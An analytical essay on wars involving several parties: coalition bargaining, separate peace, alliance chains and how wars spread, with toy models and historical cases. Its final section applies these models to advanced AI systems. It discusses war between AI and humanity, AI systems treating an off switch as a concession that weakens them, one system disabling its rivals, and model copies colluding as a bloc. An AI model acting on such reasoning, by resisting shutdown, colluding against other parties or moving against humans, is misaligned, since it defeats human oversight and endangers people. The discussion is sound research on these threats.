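In wars between states, several parties often fight on the same side. *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, a 2015 book by Scott Wolford, describes multilateral wars as among the longest and bloodiest in history. Coalition members bargain with the enemy and with one another at the same time. The members have to agree among themselves on what they are fighting for, who will do the most dangerous work and how they will divide the gains.

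A state that wants partners usually has to pay for them. In 1990, the United States cancelled nearly $7 billion of Egypt's military debt while gathering a coalition against Iraq. A partner can also demand a say in how the war is fought. Wolford argues that a coalition's leader may have to hide how far it is willing to go, because a nervous partner would otherwise leave. The enemy then underestimates the coalition and refuses to give way. For example, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, the American president said he didn't intend to send ground troops, a step several allies opposed. Yugoslavia held out for 78 days.

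Chiba (2019) analysed 255 international crises since the Second World War and found that a coalition extended a crisis by about 284 days. This estimate corrects for the possibility that states are more likely to form coalitions in crises that would have been long anyway. Coalitions took part in more than a fifth of all crises between 1946 and 2001.

Wartime partners disagree about how to share the burden, as allies do in peacetime, but they also have to consider which of them will be strongest after the war. Stalin complained throughout 1942 and 1943 that Britain and the United States had not invaded France, which left the Soviet army to do most of the fighting against Germany. He suspected they were content to let the Soviet Union and Germany exhaust each other.

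### Why a separate peace is tempting

A separate peace is a settlement that one coalition member makes with the enemy without its partners. Suppose A and B are fighting E for a prize worth 1. If the war continues, A and B will win with probability 0.7 and split the prize equally. Continuing the war costs each of the three 0.1. A and B therefore each expect (0.7 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.25, and E expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

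If B left, A's chance of winning would fall to 0.3. E can therefore offer B 0.3 of the prize to leave the war, which is more than B expects from fighting on. E and A would then fight over the remaining 0.7. E would expect (0.7 × 0.7) − 0.1 = 0.39, nearly twice as much as before, while A's expectation would drop from 0.25 to 0.11. E could instead make the same offer to A. So each partner gains by leaving and loses heavily if the other leaves first, which makes even a loyal partner watch for signs of secret talks.

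A promise not to make peace separately solves this problem only if a party would lose a great deal by breaking it. In the example, E would still gain by giving B as much as 0.57. B would turn that down only if it lost more than 0.32 by breaking its promise, and 0.32 is already more than B expects to get from the war.

Britain, France and Russia pledged in September 1914 not to make peace separately. The pledge held for more than three years, but in March 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government signed a separate peace with Germany and its allies. The Bolsheviks had taken power partly by promising to end the war, and they had no wish to protect the reputation of the government that had made the pledge.

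Coalition partners can also make a separate peace harder by demanding unconditional surrender. Once they have declared that they will discuss no terms with the enemy, any member seen discussing terms has clearly broken that commitment. Roosevelt and Churchill announced this demand in January 1943, partly to reassure Stalin that they would not make their own deal with Germany. In April 1945 Heinrich Himmler, one of Hitler's closest associates, offered to surrender to the Western powers while continuing to fight the Soviet Union. The Western powers refused and told Stalin about the offer.

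A demand for unconditional surrender may lengthen a war, because an enemy that can't negotiate terms has less reason to stop fighting. Historians still disagree about whether the Allies' demand prolonged the war with Germany. The Allies were also willing to relax it. They negotiated with Italy before its surrender in 1943, and they let Japan keep its emperor in 1945.

A coalition's enemy may fight on in the hope that the coalition will break up. Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when the Russian empress died in January 1762. Her successor admired the Prussian king and made peace within months, and Prussia survived. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, Hitler briefly hoped that the Allied coalition would break up too.

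A coalition partner can leave a war more easily if it is hard for the enemy to reach. Spain withdrew from the American-led coalition in Iraq in 2004 without needing any agreement with the insurgents. It had just elected a new prime minister who had opposed the war, and the withdrawal had more to do with this change of government than with any offer from the enemy. Mello's *Paths towards Coalition Defection* treats such withdrawals by democracies as coalition defection.

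### The War of the Spanish Succession

In 1701, England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian emperor formed a coalition against Louis XIV of France, whose grandson Philip had inherited the Spanish throne. The allies promised not to negotiate peace separately. Their original aims left room for compromise. The emperor would get some Spanish territory, the Dutch would get a barrier against France, and the English and Dutch would keep their trade.

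Portugal's conditions for joining the allies in 1703 included a promise to put the emperor's younger son, Charles, on the Spanish throne. Portugal gave the allies a base near Spain, but the promise committed them to a much larger war aim. By 1709 France was exhausted, and Louis was willing to concede almost everything the allies asked for, but they also insisted that he help remove his own grandson from Spain. He refused, and the war continued over a demand that the coalition had not made at the start.

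The partners also quarrelled over how much each should contribute. In 1712 the House of Commons complained that the Dutch had failed to provide the soldiers and ships they had promised.

By then Britain was already leaving the war. A new government that wanted peace had taken office in 1710. The next year the emperor, Charles's elder brother, died and Charles inherited the Austrian lands. An allied victory would now have put Spain and Austria under one ruler, which worried Britain as much as a French prince in Madrid did. France offered Britain separate terms, including Gibraltar, Minorca and a contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America. The two governments reached an understanding in 1711 and kept parts of it secret from Britain's allies.

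In May 1712 the British government ordered its commander to avoid battle and told the French that it had done so. In July the French defeated part of the remaining allied army at Denain. The Dutch made peace alongside Britain at Utrecht in April 1713, but got a weaker barrier than Britain had promised them in 1709. Charles fought on for almost another year and gained little, and Philip kept Spain. Barcelona, which had supported Charles, held out until September 1714 with no ally left to help it.

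### When a departure ends the war

The allies of 1701 promised not to make peace separately, which gave each of them something like a veto. The promise made them safer from betrayal, but no member could accept a good offer until all the others were satisfied, and from 1703 that meant winning Spain. Britain's departure removed both the need for its consent and the demand that had blocked peace in 1709.

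The example with A, B and E works the same way. After B leaves, A expects only 0.11 from fighting, so it would accept a settlement it would have rejected while B was its partner. E expects 0.39 from the remaining 0.7 and would concede up to 0.31 of it. The war can end as soon as they agree on a share for A between 0.11 and 0.31, and A is likely to do worse than it would have in a joint peace.

A partner's departure doesn't always help end a war. If that partner was holding the enemy back, its exit may give the enemy new hope of winning. When Russia left the First World War, Germany moved troops to the west and launched a major offensive, and the fighting there lasted another eight months.

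Still, refusing to go along with the others has opposite effects in the two settings. A rebel group that rejects a settlement can keep a whole country at war, because the others can't have peace without it. If a coalition member refuses to keep fighting, its partners may be unable to continue and have to accept a peace that none of them would have chosen.

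## How does a war between two actors spread to others?

Many wars that begin between two actors spread to others. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) reports that 40 percent of wars with more than 1,000 casualties between 1823 and 2003 involved more than two countries. An actor may enter because it has promised to help one side, fears what a rival will do after winning, lies close to the fighting, or has its own quarrel with one of the fighters.

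### Allies who bring in their own allies

Suppose A attacks B. C has promised to defend B, and D has promised to help A if anyone else joins the war against it. If both keep their promises, C and D will fight each other even though they had no dispute with each other.

Chains of promises should break fairly often. Some studies of alliances have found that allies keep their promises roughly two-thirds of the time. At that rate, C and D would both fight only 44 percent of the time, and a chain of four promises would hold about 20 percent of the time.

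A chain of alliances is stronger when each ally would be in danger if its partner lost. Suppose C and D are rivals over a prize worth 1. D can expect 0.5 of it while A survives, but only 0.2 if A is destroyed. B and C would destroy A with probability 0.8 if A fought without D, and 0.3 if D helped. Helping A therefore raises D's expected share by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If D loses only 0.1 by fighting, it will join the war whether or not it has promised to.

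Political scientists call this chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together. Christensen and Snyder expected chain-ganging when attack seems easier than defence, and buck-passing when defence seems easier. Their main example of chain-ganging is the outbreak of war in 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia mobilised to support Serbia. Germany declared war on Russia and then on France, and Britain entered after German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August.

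Treaties explain only part of this chain. Russia had no treaty that obliged it to defend Serbia. Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked, but it declared war before Russia had done so. Britain had not promised France or Russia that it would fight, though it had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality since 1839. Countries often fight alongside partners with whom they have no treaty. In the multi-country wars that Jackson and Nei examined, 61 percent of the pairs of countries on the attacking side had an alliance, compared with only 33 percent of those on the defending side.

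Historians also dispute who pulled whom into the war. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary because they were willing to fight a larger war for their own ends. If he was right, entrapment does not explain Germany's entry, because Germany was not a reluctant ally bound by its promise. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments that misjudged one another, which is more consistent with the chain-gang account.

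### Joining before a rival grows stronger

An actor with no ally in a war may still enter it to stop a rival from winning. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) models three actors in a row. B lies between A and C, which are too far apart to fight each other. B disputes one prize with A and another with C. B could settle both disputes if neither affected the other. But if B defeats A, it can send its whole army against C, and if it loses to A, it will have a smaller army to send.

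Suppose A and B are evenly matched and dispute a prize worth 1. War would do damage worth 0.1 to B and anywhere from 0 to 0.3 to A, with every amount in that range equally likely. Only A knows how much damage it would suffer. B's best offer to A is 0.4, which A refuses if it would suffer less than 0.1. War therefore breaks out a third of the time.

C must now choose between attacking B at once and waiting for the result. Its chance of beating B is 0.5 while B is busy with A. That chance will fall to 0.3 if B wins and rise to 0.6 if B loses. If B wins with probability w, C's average chance after waiting is 0.3w + 0.6(1 − w), or 0.6 − 0.3w. This is less than 0.5 when w is more than one third, and in that case C joins the war. A and B are evenly matched, so w is one half and C will enter every war between them, even though B and C have no private information about each other.

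C's decision depends on what it could get by settling later. Nakao assumes that B makes all the offers, so if C waits, B will offer it only what it could expect from war, and C loses nothing by fighting now. Suppose instead that C could expect half of what peace would save, and that war costs B and C 0.1 each. C would get 0.4 from joining, after costs, and 0.6 − 0.3w from waiting, where w is B's chance of beating A. It would join only if w was above two thirds, so an evenly matched war would not spread.

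B would promise C a larger share to stay out of its war with A, but B will have no reason to keep that promise after winning. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, except that here the shift in power comes from another war.

The result also depends on whether winning makes B stronger. If the war exhausted B so much that C would have a 0.55 chance of beating it even after B won, C would do better to wait in every case. An actor therefore does better to join early when it expects its rival to win quickly and profitably, and to wait when it expects the rival's victory to be long and exhausting.

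Nakao's example is the Napoleonic Wars, in which Russia began to challenge France in 1810, while French troops were tied down in Spain and Portugal. The timing fits, but the rest of the case fits less well, because Russia's challenge was largely to abandon Napoleon's trade blockade against Britain, and it was Napoleon who invaded Russia in 1812.

### Attacking one neighbour to be free to face another

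B may also start a war with A to be stronger against C. In Nakao's model of this case, C needs time to mobilise, and B doesn't know how much a war would hurt C. B can start the war by making an offer that A is sure to refuse.

B's chance of beating C is 0.5 now, but would be 0.7 after a victory over A and 0.4 after a defeat. If B has a 0.8 chance of beating A, fighting A raises its average chance against C to 0.64, a gain of 0.14. Suppose the prize B disputes with C is worth 2, and there is an 80 percent chance that the war with A ends before C is ready. The war then increases what B can expect to win from C by 0.8 × 0.14 × 2, or 0.224.

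A and B would each lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, but that is no longer enough to prevent war. A expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so it won't accept less than 0.1 of the prize it disputes with B. B expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, plus the 0.224 it would gain against C, so it won't accept less than 0.924. The two demands add up to more than the whole prize, so B attacks A because of its dispute with C, in which A has no part. If the chance of finishing in time were only 50 percent, B would gain just 0.14 against C, and A and B could settle.

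Nakao compares this to Germany's plan for a war against France and Russia. The Schlieffen Plan of 1905 assumed that Russia would need at least six weeks to threaten Berlin, and that Germany could defeat France in that time and then move its army east. In 1914 Belgian resistance and long supply lines slowed the German advance, Russia mobilised faster than expected, and the French and British stopped the Germans at the Marne in September. The plan helps explain why a crisis over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium and France.

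Nakao expects wars to spread more often because a neighbour joins than because the central actor attacks first, since the central actor gives up the savings from peace when it attacks. He doesn't test this prediction, which rests on his assumption that the central actor makes all the offers.

### Neighbours and old quarrels

A country can also become a target because of where it is. Suppose C lies between A and B, and B's chance of beating A would rise from 0.5 to 0.65 if its army could cross C. For a prize worth 1, the route is worth 0.15 to B. If B's losses from occupying C would be worth 0.05, B gains by attacking C, even if it wants nothing C has. C could let B's army through, but then A might attack C to close the route.

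The Netherlands stayed neutral when Britain and France declared war on Germany in 1939. Germany had no territorial claims against the Netherlands but invaded in May 1940 because of the country's strategic position (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2021, *Ties That Bias in International Conflict*).

A nearby war can also reopen an old dispute. Suppose C holds 0.3 of a prize that it disputes with A. C would normally win a war for the whole prize with probability 0.3 and suffer losses worth 0.1, so it can't credibly threaten to fight. While A is fighting B, C's chance of winning rises to 0.6, and it can expect 0.5 from attacking. A could offer C half of the prize, but C knows that A may take it back once A's army is free. C may therefore prefer to fight while A is busy.

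A war can even cause a dispute between two bystanders. In September 1939 Estonia seized a Polish submarine, the Orzeł, in the port of Tallinn, probably under German pressure. The crew overpowered their guards and escaped under fire. The Soviet Union accused Estonia of letting the crew go and used the incident as a pretext to demand military bases there. It annexed Estonia the following year.

### How much do these links raise the risk?

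In *Opportunity, Willingness, and the Diffusion of War* (1990), Siverson and Starr studied wars between 1816 and 1965. They compared baseline cases with countries that were at peace but had a neighbour or an ally at war. Either one made a country substantially more likely to enter a war, especially if it had both. In a book published the next year, they again concluded that borders and alliances together had shaped how wars spread.

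As with defence pacts, however, the link may not be what spreads the war. Two neighbours may join the same war because they care about the same land, and two allies may join because they already had a common enemy when they signed their treaty.

Gartzke and Gleditsch tried to separate these effects with data on almost every pair of countries for each year from 1950 to 1992 (271,262 observations). They tested whether a dispute between A and B was followed by a new one between A and an ally of B, or between an ally of A and an ally of B. They also measured how close each country lay to the direct line between the capitals of A and B. The table shows how much each link multiplied the odds of a new dispute. The adjusted figures are calculated from the coefficients of a model that controls for distance, shared borders, trade, democracy, relative power and alliances within the pair, and uses links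 from the year before.

| Pair of countries | Raw comparison | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a dispute and an ally of the other side | 8.25 times | 2.2 times |
| Allies of opposite sides | 2.75 times | 1.6 times |
| One side of a dispute and a country directly between the two sides | Almost 27 times | 2.9 times |

The links still matter after the adjustment, but much less than the raw comparison suggests. A pair of countries had only about a 0.4 percent chance of a new dispute in an average year, so doubling the odds still leaves the risk below 1 percent. Most of these disputes were threats or clashes short of war.

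Some of the remaining effect may have a common cause. In 1946 Britain had a dispute with Albania over the passage of British ships through the Corfu Channel, where mines struck two of them. Britain had a separate dispute that year with Yugoslavia, Albania's only ally. Gartzke and Gleditsch think the Albanian dispute made the Yugoslav one more likely. But they also report that Britain believed it faced the same threat in both, so the second dispute might have happened without the first.

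### Can any network of alliances keep the peace?

If wars can spread along alliances, countries might try to arrange their alliances so that no country dares to start a war. Jackson and Nei ask when such an arrangement would last. In their model, a country can attack with its allies, and the victim gets help from any of its allies that haven't joined the attack. The stronger side wins, after allowing for any advantage to attackers or defenders.

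A network of alliances is war-stable if it meets three conditions. First, no group of countries can defeat any other country. Second, no two countries could defeat another country by forming a new alliance. Third, no country could drop an alliance and still be safe. If it could, it would drop the alliance, because every alliance takes resources to maintain.

The case of three equally strong countries shows why these conditions are so hard to meet. If two of them can defeat the third, no arrangement is safe. Without alliances, any two can ally and attack the third. If all three are allied with one another, two can still attack the third, whose only allies are its attackers. If two can't defeat the third, each country is safe alone and has no reason to maintain alliances. Jackson and Nei prove that with three or more countries, whatever their strengths, no network that contains an alliance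 is war-stable. Nuclear weapons don't change this, because the proof covers any difference in strength and any advantage to the defender.

Countries in this model can't bargain, though. A group that can defeat a country attacks it, whereas a weak country in the bargaining model could make concessions. The theorem is therefore better evidence that alliances will keep shifting than that wars will follow.

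Trade can make a network stable in two ways. Countries keep trading partners they don't need for defence, and those partners can help them if someone attacks. An attacker would also lose its trade with the victim. In the version of the model with equal countries, suppose each country does best with ten partners and the spoils of war are small compared with the trade that war would destroy. Any network that gives each country ten partners is then stable if defenders can hold off attackers 1.22 times as strong as themselves. If countries did best with only three partners, defenders would have to hold off attackers twice as strong.

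Jackson and Nei argue that this fits what happened after the Second World War. Countries averaged about 2.5 alliances each between 1816 and 1950, and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. An alliance had a 70 percent chance of lasting another five years in the earlier period and a 95 percent chance in the later one. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90 percent after 1960, partly because there were more countries, many of them too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by about two thirds.

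The timing doesn't fit well with Jackson and Nei's explanation that growing trade made wars rarer. World exports were 11.9 percent of output in 1913, just before the First World War, and 7.1 percent in 1950. They didn't return to the 1913 level until about 1973, yet wars were already much rarer in the decades after 1950. Nuclear weapons, rising incomes and the spread of democracy may also have contributed to the decline in wars, as Jackson and Nei acknowledge.

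Their statistical results are also mixed. Between 1950 and 2000, nearby countries were less likely to be at war with each other if they traded more. For new wars, however, the result is no longer statistically significant once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair. They also cite Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely if they traded more with everyone else. Trade with others may make a country less dependent on any one neighbour.

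### Fighting among 80 groups in Congo

In the Second Congo War, other states joined both sides, and two allies ended up fighting each other. The war began in 1998, when Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion against Congo's president, Laurent Kabila, whom they had helped to power the year before. Angola, Zimbabwe and several other countries supported Kabila. Rwanda and Uganda then fell out, and their armies fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani in 1999 and 2000, killing more than 600 civilians. The rebel movement also split in two, with each country backing one part.

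*Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) studies 80 armed groups that took part in the war or the fighting that followed it, up to 2010. The average group had about three enemies and 2.4 allies. In the paper's model, each group wants a share of the same land and resources. Its strength depends on its own effort, plus part of its allies' effort, minus part of its enemies' effort, but it bears the burden of only its own effort. A group therefore has to fight harder to keep its share when its enemies increase their effort, and can do less when its allies increase theirs.

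Simply comparing how much these groups fought couldn't show who was reacting to whom, because one event might affect them all. König and colleagues therefore used rainfall. Good rains in a group's home area tend to reduce its fighting, since farm work pays better and muddy roads make it harder to move troops. If a group fights less after good rains in its enemies' area, even when the researchers account for rain in its own area, it is probably responding to its enemies.

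In this study, a group took part in about 8 more clashes for every 100 additional clashes involving its enemies, and about 11 fewer for every 100 involving its allies. Fighting by neutral groups had no clear effect. Among these groups, violence spread from enemy to enemy while allies left some of the fighting to one another, which is closer to buck-passing than to chain-ganging. But the study mostly measures how hard groups fought once they were involved, so an alliance might still draw a group into a war and then let it fight less.

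König and colleagues used these estimates to simulate policies. Removing all the foreign groups would have reduced the fighting by 27 percent, or by 41 percent if the remaining groups also changed their alliances in response. Arms embargoes did little in the simulations, because other groups fought more when the targeted ones fought less. Reconciling two enemies could sometimes prevent far more violence than the two had inflicted on each other, since their other enemies would then have less to respond to. These results depend on the assumption that each group reacts to its allies and enemies in the same way every year.

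### Are disputes with more parties more dangerous?

Gallop cites the standard data on militarised disputes, in which about 15 percent of disputes with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2 percent of disputes between two parties. The figure for disputes with exactly three parties was about 10 percent.

This doesn't show that additional parties cause war, because outsiders are more likely to join serious disputes. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 100 serious and 900 minor. A serious dispute has a 20 percent chance of becoming a war and a minor one has a 1 percent chance, whether or not outsiders join. If outsiders join 70 of the serious disputes and 25 of the minor ones, about 15 percent of the disputes they join will become wars, compared with about 2 percent of the rest.

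Some disputes have many parties because they became wars, which is the reverse of the order the comparison suggests. A war lasts longer than a brief border clash and threatens more people's interests, so outsiders have more time and more reason to join.

How researchers compile the data makes this problem worse. Gartzke and Gleditsch explain that coders decide whether related incidents belong to one dispute or several, partly by their timing and by whether the parties coordinated. Once the deaths pass the threshold for a war, the coders no longer list the incidents separately. The Second World War counts as a single dispute with many parties, while Britain's clashes with Albania and Yugoslavia in 1946 count as two disputes. A fairer comparison would count the parties that had a stake in each dispute before anyone joined it or went to war.

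## What changes when the actors are AI systems?

Most published arguments about war between advanced AI systems are about two sides. Many concern whether AI systems could avoid wars that states fail to avoid, because one program might be able to read another's code or bind itself to keep a promise. With three or more systems, two can use the same abilities against the others. Few researchers have modelled that case for AI directly, so most conclusions about it are inferences from models of states.

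### Does a list of causes cover wars among many?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. Rational agents can end up in costly conflict for the two reasons that Fearon took most seriously, private information and an inability to commit. Clifton adds miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the agents don't settle on the same one. For example, two agents might each bind themselves to accept no less than 60 percent of a prize before either knows what the other has done.

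Clifton argues that this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. The argument relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues. If agents can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, then any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. So if fully informed agents can't avoid war, they must lack at least one of these abilities.

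Kalai and colleagues proved their theorem for two players, but a similar arrangement works for three. Take the three equal actors from earlier, any two of whom can defeat the third in a war that destroys 0.2 of the prize. Each runs a program that reads the other two programs. If all three match, the program accepts an equal split, and if one differs, it helps attack the actor running that one. No actor gains by changing its program alone. But A and B can change theirs together, attack C and get 0.4 each instead of 0.33. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an equilibrium only requires that no actor can gain by changing its own program while the others keep theirs.

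Clifton's list still covers this war. If the three couldn't agree to a binding ban on ganging up before A and B paired off, the cause was an inability to commit. The list is probably complete as a way to classify wars, but it's a poor guide to preventing them, because giving A and B the ability to commit to each other solves their problem and makes C's worse.

Whether a conflict is costly in Clifton's sense also depends on who counts as involved. In the earlier bystander example, a war between A and B was worth 0.2 to each of them and 0.4 to C, who could rob the winner. If A and B can pay C 0.45 to accept peace, all three do better than in the war. If they can't, no outcome is better for all three, so the war isn't costly once C counts.

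Some agents might also value harm to their rivals. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if it rewards systems for doing better than their opponents. Whether spite is rewarded should depend on the number of opponents. Suppose a system's reward is the gap between its own score and its rivals' average, and it can give up 0.3 points to lower one rival's score by 1 point. With a single rival, the gap grows by 0.7. With ten, the rivals' average falls by only 0.1, so the gap shrinks by 0.2. Spite could still be rewarded among many rivals if only the top score counts and the target is the leader.

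### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein argues that a war between AI systems and humanity is fairly likely because the usual conditions for a settlement would be missing. The two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also doubt that AI systems are agents who need to be bargained with at all. AI systems would also keep growing stronger, which creates the commitment problem behind preventive war. Some concessions would themselves shift power. For example, AI systems that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute.

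Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side should hold back only if it's more than 50 percent sure that the other will. More sides would make restraint harder. If ten sides each hold back with probability 0.9, and one breach is enough to end all restraint, each side can be only 39 percent sure that the other nine will all hold back.

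The many-actor models suggest that it matters whether the AI side is one system or many, although Goldstein says the analysis applies equally to both because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. Humans could split a mixed AI coalition, but not a single AI, by offering some members a separate peace. Coalition members who disliked a deal could also wreck it. Goldstein recommends building AI systems in varied ways so that they find it harder to act together against humans, but doesn't discuss the drawback that humans would then have to satisfy more parties to end a war.

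Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, which they think would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts that enforced these contracts could help with commitment problems, and trade would give both sides more to lose from war. With many AI systems, the courts would also have to refuse to enforce agreements to combine against others, much as courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. The courts would need to be backed by more force than any coalition of AI systems could assemble.

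### One attacker and many defenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one AI system would permanently disable all the others, and they leave out bargaining. In the simplest version of their model, a leading system prepares an attack while a second system, which started later, prepares a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second system's lag and defence combined. If the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by a day. If scarce resources make both the attack and the defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defence is ready 126 days after the leader starts, so both systems survive.

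The model assumes that the systems take the same time to become capable of attack as of defence, so how long that takes doesn't matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence will often take longer, at least in cyberspace, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. However, a defender with enough resources may be able to find and fix nearly all weaknesses.

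Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then consider more than two systems and let each choose whether to attack. A system that wants to dominate must beat every rival's defence and spread its resources over several attacks. It also faces more rivals that might strike while it's preparing. If the systems don't know which of them is ahead, each has still more reason to defend itself. They conclude that one system is less likely to defeat all the rest when there are more of them.

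What changes depends on how different the AI systems are from each other. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of working against each of nine rivals, and the results are independent, it has a 13 percent chance of working against all nine. But if all nine share the weakness it exploits, the chance stays at 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour varied systems for this reason, though they note that variety could make it harder to align them all with human interests.

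This result covers only one kind of war, domination. The model treats an attack as a failure unless it disables everyone, but a system might gain a great deal by disabling one neighbour. Ten systems form 45 pairs that might fight, compared with one pair for two systems, so more systems could mean more wars even if no system ever disables all the others. The model also has no alliances, so the leader can't recruit a helper and the defenders can't protect one another.

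Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that humans would probably be safer with many AI systems than with one winner. If each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humans a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. With many survivors, about a tenth would be friendly, and humans might join a useful coalition, as small states sometimes do. This conclusion assumes that long wars between AI systems are rare, since humans could be casualties. They also doubt that starting more AI projects would be safer overall, because it would make dangerous systems harder to prevent or detect.

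The 10 percent argument has two further weaknesses. If all the systems come from similar training, they may nearly all be friendly or nearly all hostile, so having many adds little. A friendly tenth may also have no influence. For example, three hostile blocs might each hold 30 percent of total power and a friendly one 10 percent. If a coalition needs more than half to impose its will, any two hostile blocs are enough, and adding the friendly bloc never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If the hostile 90 percent were split equally among nine separate systems, the friendly system would be as useful a partner as any of them.

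### Copies of one model

Once developers have trained a system, they can run many copies of it, so the three blocs in this example might each consist of copies of a different model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that systems built on the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. They also describe some decision theorists' argument that if an agent's opponent reasons as it does, the agent's own choice is evidence of what the opponent will choose.

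This could prevent some wars between copies. In the earlier case where striking first gives an advantage, two evenly matched systems each hold half of the prize. A surprise attack is worth 0.55 to the attacker and leaves its victim with 0.25, and if both attack at once, each expects 0.4. A system will attack if it assumes its rival will hold back. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of its rival's, it will hold back when it's more than 75 percent sure that the two will choose alike. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because attacking doesn't cause the copy to attack. The argument also requires the copies to keep thinking alike after they have worked with different information for different users.

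Copies that trust one another already form a coalition against outsiders. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and any two could defeat the third. C could normally try to win B over with a better offer, but this won't work if A and B are copies loyal to each other. C may then concede 0.9 of the prize without a fight, and unlike the earlier settlement, this one can last. Costly conflict becomes less likely, but C keeps only 0.1 of the prize. This reasoning fails if the copies are loyal to rival owners.

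Different AI systems might also come to act as a single actor. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal that none of its members has, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. They call the idea speculative and know of no case among advanced AI agents that clearly poses a risk. If it happened, an opponent's deals with each member might not bind the group.

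### Promises that others can read

States have trouble trusting each other's promises partly because they can't see how a government will decide when the time comes. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by contrast, two agents bargain through programs that can respond to each other's contents. One agent's program might demand the whole prize if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before choosing a program, an agent can partly limit its own choice, hand the decision to a successor, or block incoming information so that a rival gains nothing by committing first.

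With three equal actors, such promises could make peace possible. States would find it hard to enforce a binding ban on two actors joining against the third, but AI systems might manage it with the matching programs described above. However, A and B could also use their programs to bind themselves to each other, and C could then no longer split them. Whether readable promises prevent this war depends on whether the ban or the alliance comes first, so the actors may race to commit.

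Early commitments are also more likely to clash when there are more actors. Suppose each actor has a 10 percent chance of binding itself to a greedy demand before it learns what the others have done. The rest can satisfy one greedy actor but not two. The chance of a clash is 1 percent with two actors, about 3 percent with three and 26 percent with ten. These figures assume that actors don't become more careful as their number grows, but they might.

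As a safeguard, Clifton suggests that agents agree to try another way of bargaining if their demands clash, and then another if that fails. With many actors, everyone who might clash would need a compatible fallback. Clifton also warns that a small improvement in agents' ability to commit could make matters worse, because they might use it to make more threats.

Promises written as readable programs could remove much of the uncertainty about alliances. In the earlier example of emboldenment, A resisted B's demand because it doubted that C would fight for B. If A could read C's program and see that C would fight, A would concede. C could also promise to fight only if A attacked first, a kind of promise that Trager found hard for states to make credible. The program would still have to judge who attacked first, and B could forge the evidence.

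An ally that can't break its promise has to join even a war it would rather avoid. Among states, a chain of four promises might hold only about 20 percent of the time, but it would hold every time if programs always kept their promises. More wars would then spread along the whole chain unless reliable promises prevented at least about 80 percent of the initial wars. Wars could plausibly become less frequent but larger.

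Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that a few agents could set off commitments that cascade through a network. They add that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and letting agents renegotiate when circumstances change. Both measures would reduce the risk of automatic entrapment, but an ally could again fear abandonment.

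Binding promises could also make buck-passing worse. If B, C and D are all in danger from A, each would like to be first to bind itself not to resist, leaving the others to do so. If all three bind themselves before learning what the others have promised, nobody resists. A promise to resist only if enough others do would avoid this, but an actor that has already bound itself to stay out can't make that promise.

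### Who is allowed to inspect?

An AI system could reveal its strength and intentions by letting a rival inspect it. The inspection might also expose its weaknesses, so Clifton suggests that two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what is needed for a deal. The systems could then replace the war with a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as the war would have.

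Clifton doubts this will always be possible. Early AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another properly. They might also lose ground to rivals while redesigning themselves to be easier to inspect. And running expensive simulations of a very complex system might be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight.

Even perfect inspection can create private information when there are more than two actors. In an earlier example, A and B settled when neither knew whether C would help B, but there was an even chance of war when only B knew. So if C lets B inspect it, and A knows this but can't see the result, the chance of war rises from zero to one half.

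Letting B show A the result could restore peace. B would show it whenever C was going to help, so A would take B's silence to mean that C would stay out. In either case, A would then make a demand that B would accept. Economists call this kind of inference from silence unravelling. It works only if A knows that B has the proof and could show it without revealing anything A could use against B or C.

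Full inspection by everyone isn't always best either. In one of Gallop's examples, peace was possible only while one player overestimated another's strength, and inspection would correct that mistake.

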